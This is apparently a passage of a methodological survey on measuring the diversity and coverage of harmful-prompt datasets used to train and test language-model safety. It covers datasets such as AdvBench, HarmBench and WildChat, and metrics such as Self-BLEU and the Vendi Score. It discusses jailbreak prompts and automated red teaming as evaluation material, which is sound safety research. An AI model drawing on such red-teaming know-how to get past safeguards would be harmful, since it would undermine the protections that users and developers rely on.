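# Measuring the Diversity and Coverage of Harmful-Prompt Datasets

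## Harmful-prompt sets, where they come from, and what diversity and coverage mean

A harmful prompt is a user message that asks a language model for something its policy forbids, or that a safety filter (a separate program that screens messages) should flag. Developers collect these prompts into datasets for training and testing. In training, they pair them with refusals or safe answers, or label them for a filter, so that the model or filter learns to handle new messages. In testing, they send the prompts to a finished model and record the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce a forbidden answer.

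Most published sets are built for testing. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024, including bias tests as well as harmful prompts. Of these, 112 were built for evaluation alone and only six specifically for training. But prompts built for one purpose are sometimes used for the other. For the safety training of K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model, six annotators wrote about 1,200 prompts, and the developers then added public datasets, including ToxicChat, a dataset for evaluating moderation systems (*LLM360 K2*, 2025).

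### Three sources and five recurring datasets

A log-derived set takes its prompts from records of real conversations with a chatbot, usually after filtering. A crowd-written set comes from people whom researchers recruited to write harmful prompts. A generated set contains prompts that a language model wrote from instructions, seed examples or templates. Many datasets fit none of these descriptions because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. Röttger and colleagues classed 70 of their 144 datasets as hand-written, mostly by the researchers who wrote the accompanying paper. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of model-written text. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models.

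Five datasets recur in work on the subject.

- **AdvBench** contains 520 short instructions and is a generated set. Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), wrote 50 examples by hand and repeatedly showed five of them to an uncensored chat model, asking for ten more each time. (A later review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), describes the prompts as hand-curated, which the original appendix contradicts.)
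- **HarmBench** holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in seven subject categories. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, condensed the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote the behaviours themselves with that summary as a guide.
- **Anthropic's red-team data**, part of the company's public HH-RLHF repository, is the standard crowd-written set. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowdworkers try to make a chatbot misbehave and collected 38,961 attempts, about 80% of them from about 50 people.
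- **LMSYS-Chat-1M** is a log of one million conversations with 25 models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, gathered it between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could compare models side by side.
- **WildChat** is a log of about one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish. A larger release runs to July 2025, though *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in its later traffic.

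The two logs consist mostly of harmless conversation, so the contents of a harmful-prompt set drawn from them depend on the filter used. Zhao, Ren and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns and the open-source Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. A manual check found that most of the turns flagged by only one tool were toxic. Two teams using different filters on the same log could therefore end up with sets that share only about a third of their combined contents.

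### Request, phrasing and tactic

Prompts can differ in what the user asks for (the request), how it is worded (the phrasing) and any device meant to get past a refusal (the tactic). Rewording "How do I pick a lock?" nine times, for example in slang, in formal English or with spelling mistakes, gives ten phrasings of one request, counting the original. Keeping the frame "How do I …?" but asking about picking a lock, forging a signature, dodging a train fare and seven other things gives ten requests in one phrasing. Claiming to be a locksmith is a tactic, and a user can add it to any of these prompts.

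Both collections have ten items, but neither can replace the other. An evaluator needs the ten questions to find out whether a model helps with forgery, and the ten rewordings to find out whether it stops refusing when the user writes in slang.

HarmBench builds this separation into its design. Its basic unit, the behaviour, is a request. An attack method writes a set of test prompts for each behaviour, and the success rate for that behaviour is the share of those prompts that elicit it. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed earlier evaluations and found that most contained fewer than 100 unique behaviours, so a prompt count can be a poor guide to the number of requests behind it. In logs, it can also be a poor guide to the number of tactics. Many of the jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of refusing) in WildChat are exact copies of texts that circulate online; one appears 3,903 times,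 from 211 users.

### Diversity, coverage and representativeness

Diversity is how much the items in a set differ from each other. Computing it requires only the set and a way to compare two items.

Coverage is the share of a stated target that is represented in the prompt set. If the target is a list of *K* harm categories, coverage is the number of categories with at least one prompt, divided by *K*. If the target is a reference set of other prompts, such as a sample of logged traffic, coverage is the share of reference prompts that have a sufficiently similar prompt in the set being measured.

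Representativeness is how closely the frequencies in the set match those in a stated population of prompts. If *p*ₖ is the share of category *k* in the set and *q*ₖ is its share in the population, then ½ Σ|*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ| is one simple measure of the mismatch. It is 0 if all the shares agree and 1 if the set and the population have no category in common.

Researchers often use these terms more loosely. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, include both self-similarity and coverage in "diversity" and define the ideal dataset as one spread uniformly over everything that could be in it. By that definition, a perfectly diverse set is representative only if the population is also uniform. Zhao, Ren and colleagues instead use "coverage" to mean how well a model trained on one dataset predicts the text of another.

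A dataset can easily have one of the three properties and lack another. A thousand prompts on burglary, fraud and forgery, written in many different styles, would score well on diversity but contain nothing on self-harm, and the score would not reveal the gap. In *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) make the general point that measures based on pairwise similarity indicate how alike the items are but not what is missing.

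HarmBench covers all seven of its own categories, but its proportions do not resemble those of any known traffic. Of its 510 behaviours, 100 concern copyright, while sexual content has no category of its own, although it makes up 88.51% of the user turns in WildChat that OpenAI's tool flagged as toxic. Zhao, Ren and colleagues report those flags in only five categories (harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence), so their figures do not measure how often requests about cybercrime or chemical weapons occur.

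A set that matches traffic may have almost nothing on rare, severe harms. Self-harm accounts for about 0.05% of WildChat turns, so a random sample of 1,000 turns would contain half a self-harm prompt on average and has about a 61% chance of containing none. Keeping only flagged material still yields few examples. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 863 of the 54,427 flagged conversations involved self-harm, or about 16 in every 1,000.

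"Real traffic" also comes from different populations. Sexual content appears in 62% of the flagged LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, well below its share in WildChat, even allowing for WildChat's figure counting turns rather than conversations. The logs also differ outside the harmful part. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both, found a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and one of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) characterises the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. The WildChat paper warns that its users probably lean towards the IT community and that anonymity may have attracted toxic content. A claim of representativeness therefore has to name its population, and neither log can be taken to represent chatbot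 users in general without further argument.

### Which property serves which use

Diversity matters most for training because a model has to refuse requests and wordings that were not in its training data. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that diverse data chiefly improves performance on inputs unlike those seen in training, while data quality improves performance on familiar ones. Their evidence comes largely from general instruction and reasoning tasks, so their conclusion plausibly applies to refusals, but this has not been established. They also report that quality and diversity often trade off against each other.

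A worst-case test checks whether any forbidden request gets through, so it needs coverage of every category, even those that are rare in practice. A category without prompts yields no evidence. But coverage is measured against a list of categories, and the list may leave some risks out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and judged that 170 (81%) test only risks that were known and specified in advance.

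Estimating harm in deployment requires a prompt set that represents real traffic, or at least data on how often each kind of prompt occurs, so that the results can be reweighted. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category (1 − refusal rate) by the category's prevalence in real traffic. They illustrate this by combining the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the AIR 2024 benchmark with prevalences from WildChat.

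| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence | 0.806 | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is recomputed from the formula because the values Yu and colleagues print, about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, do not follow from their own inputs and reverse the order of the two categories. Their main point holds after the correction, since failure rates differ by a factor of nine at most, while estimated failures differ by a factor of about 800. The calculation assumes that the model refuses WildChat's self-harm messages as often as it refuses the benchmark's, which may be false if real users phrase things less bluntly. It also leaves out severity, although one harmful answer to a person in crisis may matter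 more than hundreds of explicit stories.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Shared words are a weak guide to whether two prompts ask for the same thing, so many measures compare prompts through embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model assigns to a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

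cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results; the denominator is the product of their lengths.

Suppose a model with only two dimensions places "How do I pick a lock?" at (4, 3), "What opens a lock without its key?" at (3, 4) and "How do I forge a signature?" at (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5, so the denominator of the cosine similarity is 25 for every pair. For the two lock questions the numerator is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For the first lock question and the forgery question the numerator is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so a prompt at (8, 6) would have similarity 1 with the one at (4, 3).

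Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, and a single coordinate seldom has a meaning people can read, but the calculation is the same. Zheng and colleagues mapped what people type by embedding the user prompts from 100,000 English conversations, sorting them into 20 clusters and having GPT-4 summarise the prompts nearest each cluster's centre. Three clusters contained unsafe topics. They also found clusters full of near-identical text, possibly submitted by scripts, and cautioned that the distribution might not reflect real-world use.

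The numbers depend on the model that produced the vectors. Nguyen and Ploeger point out that embedding quality can vary between topics and dialects, and that embeddings capture style as well as meaning. This is a serious problem for harmful prompts because a single similarity score combines the request, its phrasing and the tactic. Two prompts that place unrelated requests in the same long jailbreak text may look like near-duplicates because most of their words are identical.

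### What a claim of diversity requires

A high score is therefore not by itself evidence that a set is diverse in the sense its makers intend. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe what such evidence would look like in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets, published by September 2022, whose creators had presented them as more diverse. The creators of only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. For 48.5%, the creators benchmarked a model's performance on the new dataset, but performance can improve for reasons unrelated to diversity, such as the model finding a shortcut. Creators also tended to equate size with diversity.

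Their remedy comes from measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with quantities nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Dataset creators should first define the construct (what exactly is supposed to vary), then choose observable indicators for it, and then check that the measurement is reliable (repeating it gives consistent results) and valid (it captures the construct and not something else). A valid measure should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not respond to things unrelated to that construct (discriminant validity).

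The lock-picking collections can serve as a small test of discriminant validity. The ten different questions should score far higher than the ten rewordings on a measure of request diversity, and far lower on a measure of phrasing diversity. A measure that gives both collections similar scores is not separating the two constructs. To test convergent validity, one could check whether a count of categories and an embedding-based score rank the same datasets the same way. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues advise repeating embedding-based scores in several embedding spaces. Reliability is a particular worry for crowd-written sets. When some 50 people write four-fifths of the prompts, recruiting again under the same instructions could produce a noticeably different set.

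None of the 135 datasets is later than September 2022, so the review missed nearly all of the harmful-prompt sets now in use, but the habit it describes is visible in them too. Ganguli and colleagues observed more diverse attacks in their data than in an earlier red-team set. They said they had not quantified this difference and attributed it at least partly to having collected more data. This explanation confuses size with diversity, which Zhao, Andrews and colleagues warn against. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) still found that it is often unclear which definition of diversity a paper uses.

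Zhao, Andrews and colleagues concede that their measurement programme adds to the burden of documentation, which the field already undervalues. Nguyen and Ploeger caution against optimising a diversity score blindly, since relevance may suffer. For example, adding bizarre requests that nobody would type, or that no policy forbids, would raise the score of almost any set of harmful prompts.

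## Counting shared words and phrases

The simplest diversity measures use only the words in the prompts. They need no embedding model, and anyone can check a small case by hand. Four appear repeatedly in the literature: the type-token ratio, distinct-n, Self-BLEU and ROUGE-L filtering.

Two pairs of prompts can show whether such measures depend on the request or on its phrasing. The lock pair, "How do I pick a lock" and "Ways to open a door without its key", makes much the same request in different words. The review pair, "Write a fake review for a hotel" and "Write a fake review for a dentist", changes only the target.

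### Type-token ratio and distinct-n

Linguists call every running word in a text a token and every different word a type. The type-token ratio compares the two counts:

type-token ratio = number of different words / number of words

A value near 1 means hardly any words repeat. The lock pair has 14 tokens, of which only "a" occurs twice, so its ratio is 13/14 = 0.93. The review pair also has 14 tokens but only 7 types, so its ratio is 0.50.

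Words such as "a" and "for" recur in any English text and lower the ratio. *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian benchmark for social bias, removes such stop words before computing it. Without them, the review pair has eight tokens and five types, a ratio of 0.63, and the lock pair's ratio rises to 1. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, points to a variant, HD-D, for comparing texts of different lengths.

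Distinct-n applies the same idea to n-grams, which are sequences of *n* adjacent words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / number of n-grams

For *n* = 2 the sequences are bigrams. The six words of "How do I pick a lock" form five bigrams (how do, do I, I pick, pick a, a lock), and the eight words of the other lock question form seven. None of the twelve repeats, so distinct-2 is 12/12 = 1. Each review prompt has six bigrams, and five of them (write a, a fake, fake review, review for, for a) occur in both prompts. Seven of the twelve bigrams are therefore different, so distinct-2 is 7/12, or about 0.58.

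Distinct-n is calculated in several ways. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) distinguishes the string level, which counts repetition within one text, from the set level, which counts it across texts. Only the set level measures a dataset's diversity, since a thousand copies of a prompt with no repeated words would each score a perfect 1 at the string level. For the set level, that paper joins all the texts before counting. If done literally, this creates an extra bigram wherever two texts meet ("hotel write"), which would raise the review pair's score from 7/12 to 8/13. The effect is small for long texts but noticeable for seven-word prompts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) uses the complement, the share of repeated n-grams, so a high value means low diversity. *Generative AI-Based Text Generation Methods Using Pre-Trained GPT-2 Model*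 (2024) describes distinct-n as a plain count of different n-grams, which grows with every prompt added.

All these versions treat any new spelling as a new word, so adding a misspelled or translated copy of a prompt raises the score. A dataset of one request translated into 60 languages would have a distinct-2 close to 1.

### Self-BLEU

Researchers first used BLEU to grade machine translations by their word overlap with human ones. *Texygen* (2018), a benchmarking platform for text generators, turned it inwards to detect mode collapse, the failure in which a generator keeps producing nearly the same text. The calculation has four steps:

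1. Take one prompt *x* from the set *S* and treat all the others as references.
2. For each length *n* from 1 to *N* (usually 4), find *p*ₙ, the share of the n-grams in *x* that also occur in a reference. A word that *x* repeats counts only as often as some single reference contains it.
3. Combine the shares into BLEU(*x*) = *b* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*), with *n* running up to *N*. The factor *b* lowers the score of a text that is shorter than its references.
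4. Repeat for every prompt and average: Self-BLEU(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ BLEU(*x*, *S* without *x*).

A high value means that the prompts resemble each other, so many papers report the complement, 1 − Self-BLEU, which rises with diversity.

The two prompts in the review pair share 6 of 7 single words, 5 of 6 bigrams, 4 of 5 three-word sequences and 3 of 4 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 3/7, its fourth root is 0.81, and the complement is 0.19. The lock pair shares only the word "a", so its *p*₂ is 0, which makes the product 0 and the complement 1. Such zeros are common with short prompts. Software commonly replaces them with small positive values, and the choice of value affects the result.

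Because Self-BLEU pools the references, a prompt scores 1 if it has even one exact copy elsewhere in the set. A set of 100 different prompts and one copy of each therefore has a Self-BLEU of 1, the same as a set of 200 copies of a single prompt. Distinct-2 can reach 0.5 for the first set but cannot exceed 0.005 for the second. This may partly explain the mixed record described in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, which cites work that found Self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse, the purpose for which Texygen introduced it.

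The score also takes a lot of computation, since comparing each of 10,000 prompts with the other 9,999 requires about 100 million comparisons. Researchers often compute it on a sample instead, but a larger sample offers more chances of a match, as *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (2020) shows with a formula for single words. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the sample sizes are known, and *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that Texygen's sample size is unclear.

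### ROUGE-L filtering

ROUGE is a family of overlap scores for judging summaries. The version called ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that two texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its balanced form,

ROUGE-L(*x*, *y*) = 2 · LCS(*x*, *y*) / (words in *x* + words in *y*)

The review prompts have six words in common in the same order, so the score is 12/14 = 0.86. The lock prompts have one, which gives 2/14 = 0.14. Because gaps are allowed, adding words to a copied prompt lowers the score only slightly. "Write a fake five-star review for a hotel" still scores 0.93 against the original, counting "five-star" as one word.

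Builders of generated sets can use ROUGE-L as a filter. It compares each new prompt with every prompt already in the set and discards the new one if the highest score reaches a cut-off, for example 0.7. At that cut-off, the filter would keep the second lock question and discard the dentist prompt. The result depends on order, since whichever review prompt comes first stays. All pairs of surviving prompts score below the cut-off, so if the builder then reports low word overlap as a sign of diversity, that overlap is mainly a result of the filtering.

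The table compares the four measures. Each is expressed so that a higher score means more diversity. Self-BLEU uses single words and omits the length factor.

| Measure | Lock pair | Review pair |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU, single words | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 1 − ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Every measure scores the lock pair as far more diverse than the review pair. That order is right for phrasing but wrong for requests, because the lock pair adds no new request, while the review pair adds a new target. Word measures would therefore pass the earlier test of discriminant validity as measures of phrasing but fail it as measures of requests. They also give lower scores to a set like AdvBench because of its stock phrases, however varied its requests may be.

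### Many nouns in few sentence frames

Sets built from templates have the same structure as the review pair, but on a large scale. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built one called MSafeTemp for training and testing models in many languages. A language model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled slots, such as "illicit substance", translates the remaining sentence, and fills the slots with new words. The test portion starts from 200 HarmBench behaviours and covers 60 languages. Each behaviour has a main template and two paraphrases per language, and each template receives up to five sets of fills.

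Neuwinger and colleagues recognised that such a dataset can look large and still be redundant if the generator keeps producing the same few words. To check for this, they recovered the slot fills from the finished prompts and divided the number of distinct fills by the total, in effect a type-token ratio for slots. The HarmBench-based harmful prompts contain 311,986 fills, of which 219,225 are distinct, a ratio of 0.70. In 91.6% of template-slot pairs, every fill was different. This is good evidence that the generator did not rely on a small set of repeated fills.

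This is not evidence of 219,225 different requests, because the count treats each language separately. EternalBlue, a well-known software exploit, appears in all 60 languages and is counted 60 times. The count also treats inflected forms of the same noun as different, and about 18% of the recovered fills still include a neighbouring word. When Neuwinger and colleagues cut every word to its first five letters to merge inflected forms, the ratio fell to 0.65, which they regard as a conservative lower bound.

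More importantly, the slot ratio doesn't measure variation in the sentence around the slot. The English portion has 3,646 distinct fills but at most 600 templates, which derive from 200 requests. If the review frame were filled with five different businesses, its slot ratio would be 5/5 = 1. Distinct-2 for the same five prompts would be 10/30 = 0.33, because five of the six bigrams in each prompt never change. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of the set.

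A new fill can change the request, as when it names a different drug, or leave it the same, as when it renames a character in a story. MSafeTemp's larger training portion, which starts from 2,500 prompts in another dataset, WildGuardMix, has almost the same ratio for its harmful fills (0.71). Many of its prompts are role-play or fiction, and in 35 of its languages the person slots hold 24,608 different first names. Neuwinger and colleagues note that a character's name does not affect how harmful the prompt is. They also attribute the dataset's scale to controlled variation of each starting prompt, and they kept all variants of a prompt together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

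### Words, sentences and topics compared

Toy examples and templates exaggerate the gap between words and content. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, measured it on freely written text. Their score applies to model outputs, not to a set of prompts. They collected over 80,000 items from 23 models, each consisting of an invented user query, a safe answer and an unsafe answer of at least 50 words. For each model they computed diversity at three levels:

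- **Word level:** the complement of Self-BLEU, averaged over sequences of three, four and five words.
- **Sentence level:** 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each text's embedding and those of its 16 nearest neighbours.
- **Topic level:** the share of topics that the model's texts reach, after a clustering program has sorted the texts into topics. This is a coverage measure, with the discovered topics as its target.

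The formula for the combined score rescales each level to run from 0 to 1 and takes the mean.

The correlations between the levels range from 0.47 to 0.51. Ma and colleagues conclude that the levels capture complementary aspects of diversity. That is plausible, although measurement noise would also weaken the correlations. Results for individual models support their conclusion more clearly. The table shows five of the nine models that Ma and colleagues ran on all 57 of their harm subcategories.

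| Model | Word level | Sentence level | Topics reached | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.490 | 72.9% | 0.674 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.747 | 0.539 | 64.5% | 0.644 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.617 | 0.497 | 48.3% | 0.532 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.797 | 0.390 | 39.8% | 0.529 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.391 | 0.374 | 34.8% | 0.371 |

GPT-5.4-Nano has the second-highest score of the nine at the word level but the second-lowest at the sentence and topic levels. Ma and colleagues interpret this as varied wording without equally varied meanings or topics. Ranked by Self-BLEU alone, it would be well above Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which scores higher at the other two levels.

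The combined column hides this difference because the two models' scores there are only 0.003 apart. The printed values match a plain average of the three columns, without the formula's rescaling. Plain averaging gives little weight to the sentence level, where all nine models lie between 0.374 and 0.539. Rescaling each column across the nine models would put Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at about 0.55 and GPT-5.4-Nano at about 0.40.

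Harmful prompts are often a single sentence, and few share a run of three to five words unless they come from the same template. The correlations between levels could therefore be quite different for a set of such prompts.

HarmProfile's generation process also used a check similar to the ROUGE-L gate. The software compared each new item with all earlier ones, using a weighted mix of embedding similarity and BM25, a word-matching score from search engines. If the highest score passed a threshold, the software reminded the model to explore areas it had covered less. Combining the two measures makes it harder for a model to pass the check by rewording alone.

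### One-word Self-BLEU in red teaming

Despite these limits, word overlap remains a main measure of diversity in research on automated red teaming, in which one model writes test prompts for another. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite up to 150 HarmBench prompts from the point of view of a persona, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, and tested the rewritten prompts on six target models. *PersonaTeaming* uses 1 − Self-BLEU on single words as its main diversity score, to match earlier work in the field. That is a sensible reason, but the score still can't detect the kinds of variation it missed in that earlier work.

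A score based on single words ignores even word order. "How can a landlord spy on a tenant" and "How can a tenant spy on a landlord" contain the same eight words, so their diversity is 0, although the culprit and the victim are swapped. The score measures how much vocabulary the prompts share, whether the shared words belong to the request, the phrasing or the tactic.

Averaged over the six targets, the method without personas scored 0.592. Using a fixed political strategist persona lowered the score to 0.553, while generating a new ordinary-user persona to suit each prompt raised it to 0.670. Deng and colleagues say the score dropped because all prompts written for one persona share elements tied to it. By the same logic, some of the rise may come from each persona's own vocabulary, which would raise the score even if the requests stayed the same.

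Two other measures in the paper, both based on embeddings, allow a partial check. They compare how successful prompts differ from their starting prompts and from the nearest unsuccessful prompts. For the generated user personas, both measures rise along with the word score. For the fixed yoga instructor, the word score is 0.633, which is 7% above that of the method without personas, but both embedding measures match that method's values to three decimals. The check is imperfect because it covers only successful prompts and compares the changes made to prompts, not the prompts themselves. Still, the yoga instructor's higher word score could come almost entirely from new words.

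One-word Self-BLEU can detect gross repetition. When Deng and colleagues used generated user personas without the underlying method's grid of risk categories and attack styles, the prompts for one target, Qwen2.5-72B, became near-copies of their starting prompts. The Self-BLEU diversity score fell to 0.10, compared with 0.62 for the grid without personas, and both embedding measures fell sharply. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the embedding measure based on starting prompts also dropped by almost half, from 1.67 to 0.94, but the Self-BLEU diversity score stayed at 0.60. Similar small edits to varied starting prompts would produce this pattern, since the rewritten prompts would keep the variety of the originals.

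A score's name can also be misleading. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Lexical Diversity" for model responses that is 1 minus the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. Comparing it with a Self-BLEU complement would mean comparing similarity in meaning with overlap in wording, even though both scores are called diversity and rise as texts become less alike.

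## Measuring spread in embedding space

Two prompts with no words in common can still have similar embeddings, so embedding measures can detect repetition that word counts miss. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides diversity measures into those based on distances, clustering or a language model's judgement. The distance and clustering measures both start from *n* prompts, an embedding with *d* coordinates for each, and the cosine similarity *s*(*i*, *j*) of every pair. The distance between two prompts is usually 1 − *s*(*i*, *j*). None of the basic measures needs an outside reference set.

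### Averages over all pairs

The most common measure is the mean similarity of all pairs:

mean similarity = Σ *s*(*i*, *j*) / (number of pairs), with *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs

A lower mean pairwise cosine similarity means a more diverse set, and many papers report 1 minus the mean. AdvBench's 520 prompts form 134,940 pairs, but the mean can be computed without comparing each pair. If each of the *n* embeddings is scaled to length 1 and *S* is the sum of the scaled vectors, the mean equals (|*S*|² − *n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)). For embeddings with *d* dimensions, this takes about *n* · *d* steps, which is less computation than the other measures here need.

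The shortcut also shows that, for a given number of prompts, the mean depends only on the length of *S*. This is a weakness because two sets of the same size whose vector sums have the same length get the same score, however differently their prompts are arranged.

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a similarity of this kind on harmful prompts and found 0.61 within Anthropic's red-team data and 0.41 within its own training set. The formula in the appendix averages all pairs, but the main text describes averaging each prompt's highest similarity to the target set. The reported numbers fit the formula better. A prompt's closest match in its own set is itself, so the average of the highest similarities within a set would be 1 unless the calculation skipped self-matches. The value between the two sets is also the same in both directions (0.3699), which the method in the main text would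 rarely produce.

The similarity between Anthropic's data and BeaverTails, another safety dataset, is also 0.61, so a pair of prompts drawn across the two datasets is about as similar as a pair drawn from Anthropic's alone. Much of the 0.61 may reflect what such prompts generally have in common under that embedding model rather than repetition within Anthropic's set.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

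A second measure looks only at each prompt's surroundings:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/*n*) Σ *d*(*i*, *N*ₖ(*i*))

Here *N*ₖ(*i*) is the *k*-th closest prompt to prompt *i*, and *k* is usually 1. Some versions average the distances to all *k* nearest neighbours, and Ma and colleagues' sentence-level score does this with *k* = 16. A brute-force search compares every pair, which takes about *n*² · *d* steps.

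*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 diversity measures on 53 datasets of 10,000 ordinary instructions each, including some deliberately filled with duplicates. Summed pairwise distance largely missed the duplicates because distant pairs dominate the sum. Nearest-neighbour distance penalised them too heavily.

A dataset of 100 unrelated prompts plus one exact copy of each shows how large both errors can be. Only 100 of its 19,900 pairs are identical, so if unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0, the mean similarity is about 0.005, almost the same as for 200 unrelated prompts. The nearest-neighbour distance with *k* = 1 is 0, the same as for 200 copies of one prompt. Self-BLEU also gives these last two datasets the same score. A larger *k* reduces the penalty for duplicates, but a few copies may then go unnoticed.

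Yang and colleagues also found that each measure gives higher scores to datasets selected by the same criterion. A filter that rejects close matches therefore guarantees a large nearest-neighbour distance, just as ROUGE-L filtering guarantees low word overlap.

### Clusters and near-duplicates at a threshold

A threshold turns similarities into counts. The evaluator links any two prompts whose similarity reaches a cut-off *t*, such as 0.9, and counts the resulting clusters. A prompt with no link forms a cluster of its own. The near-duplicate share is the proportion of prompts with at least one link:

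near-duplicate share = (number of prompts with a neighbour at similarity ≥ *t*) / *n*

This share overstates how much of the set is redundant because it counts every prompt in a cluster, including the one that would be kept. In the set of 100 prompts and their copies, the share is 100%, but removing the duplicates would leave half the set. If 40% of a set are near-duplicates, removing all but one from each cluster deletes between 20% of the set (if they form pairs) and almost 40% (if they form one large cluster). Both the share and the number of clusters are needed to work out the redundant proportion.

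Links can also form chains. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join one cluster even when A and C are not similar. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) mentions a stricter count from drug research, the size of the largest subset in which every pair is below the similarity threshold. Finding that subset exactly is hard for large sets. Another problem with both counts is that a pair at 0.899 counts as two separate prompts, while a pair at 0.901 counts as duplicates.

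### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng wanted a measure that needs neither a threshold nor a reference set. They borrowed from ecology, where a habitat's diversity is the exponential of the entropy of its species shares. A habitat with four equally common species scores 4, and the score falls towards 1 if one species dominates.

Prompts don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi Score derives the shares from the similarities:

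1. Put all similarities into an *n* × *n* matrix *K*, with 1s on the diagonal because every prompt is identical to itself.
2. Divide *K* by *n* and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares.
3. Compute Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 · ln 0 as 0.

When a set consists of unrelated clusters of exact copies, the non-zero eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the set. In other sets, they measure how the variation is divided among independent directions in embedding space.

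The Vendi Score is an effective number, so a score of 50 means that the set is as diverse as 50 unrelated prompts. A set of *n* prompts scores *n* if all are unrelated and 1 if all are identical. Copying the whole set does not change the score, so the 100 unrelated prompts and their copies score 100, while 200 copies of one prompt score 1. The mean similarity lacks this scale. If many prompts are spread equally over *m* unrelated clusters of copies, the Vendi Score is *m*, but 1 minus the mean similarity is about 1 − 1/*m*, which rises from 0.50 to 0.75 between two and four clusters and only from 0.990 to 0.995 between 100 and 200.

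Finding the eigenvalues of an *n* × *n* matrix takes about *n*³ steps. With cosine similarity, an evaluator can find the same non-zero eigenvalues from a *d* × *d* matrix in about *d*² · *n* steps. For 10,000 prompts and 384 coordinates, this reduces roughly a trillion steps to 1.5 billion. Because a *d* × *d* matrix has only *d* eigenvalues, no set of prompts embedded in 384 coordinates can score above 384 with cosine similarity.

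Frequency affects the result too. Suppose 990 prompts are copies of one request and ten are copies of an unrelated one. The Vendi Score is 1.06, so the rare request hardly counts. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score with an order *q* that controls this weighting:

Vendi Score of order *q* = (Σ λᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The original score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. At order 0.1, the example scores 1.72, close to the two requests it contains. At infinite order, the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue and is 1/0.99 = 1.01. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders of 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication. Small orders suit a worst-case test better because it needs the rare requests.

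### Three sets with the same mean similarity

Three sets of four prompts show how the measures come apart.

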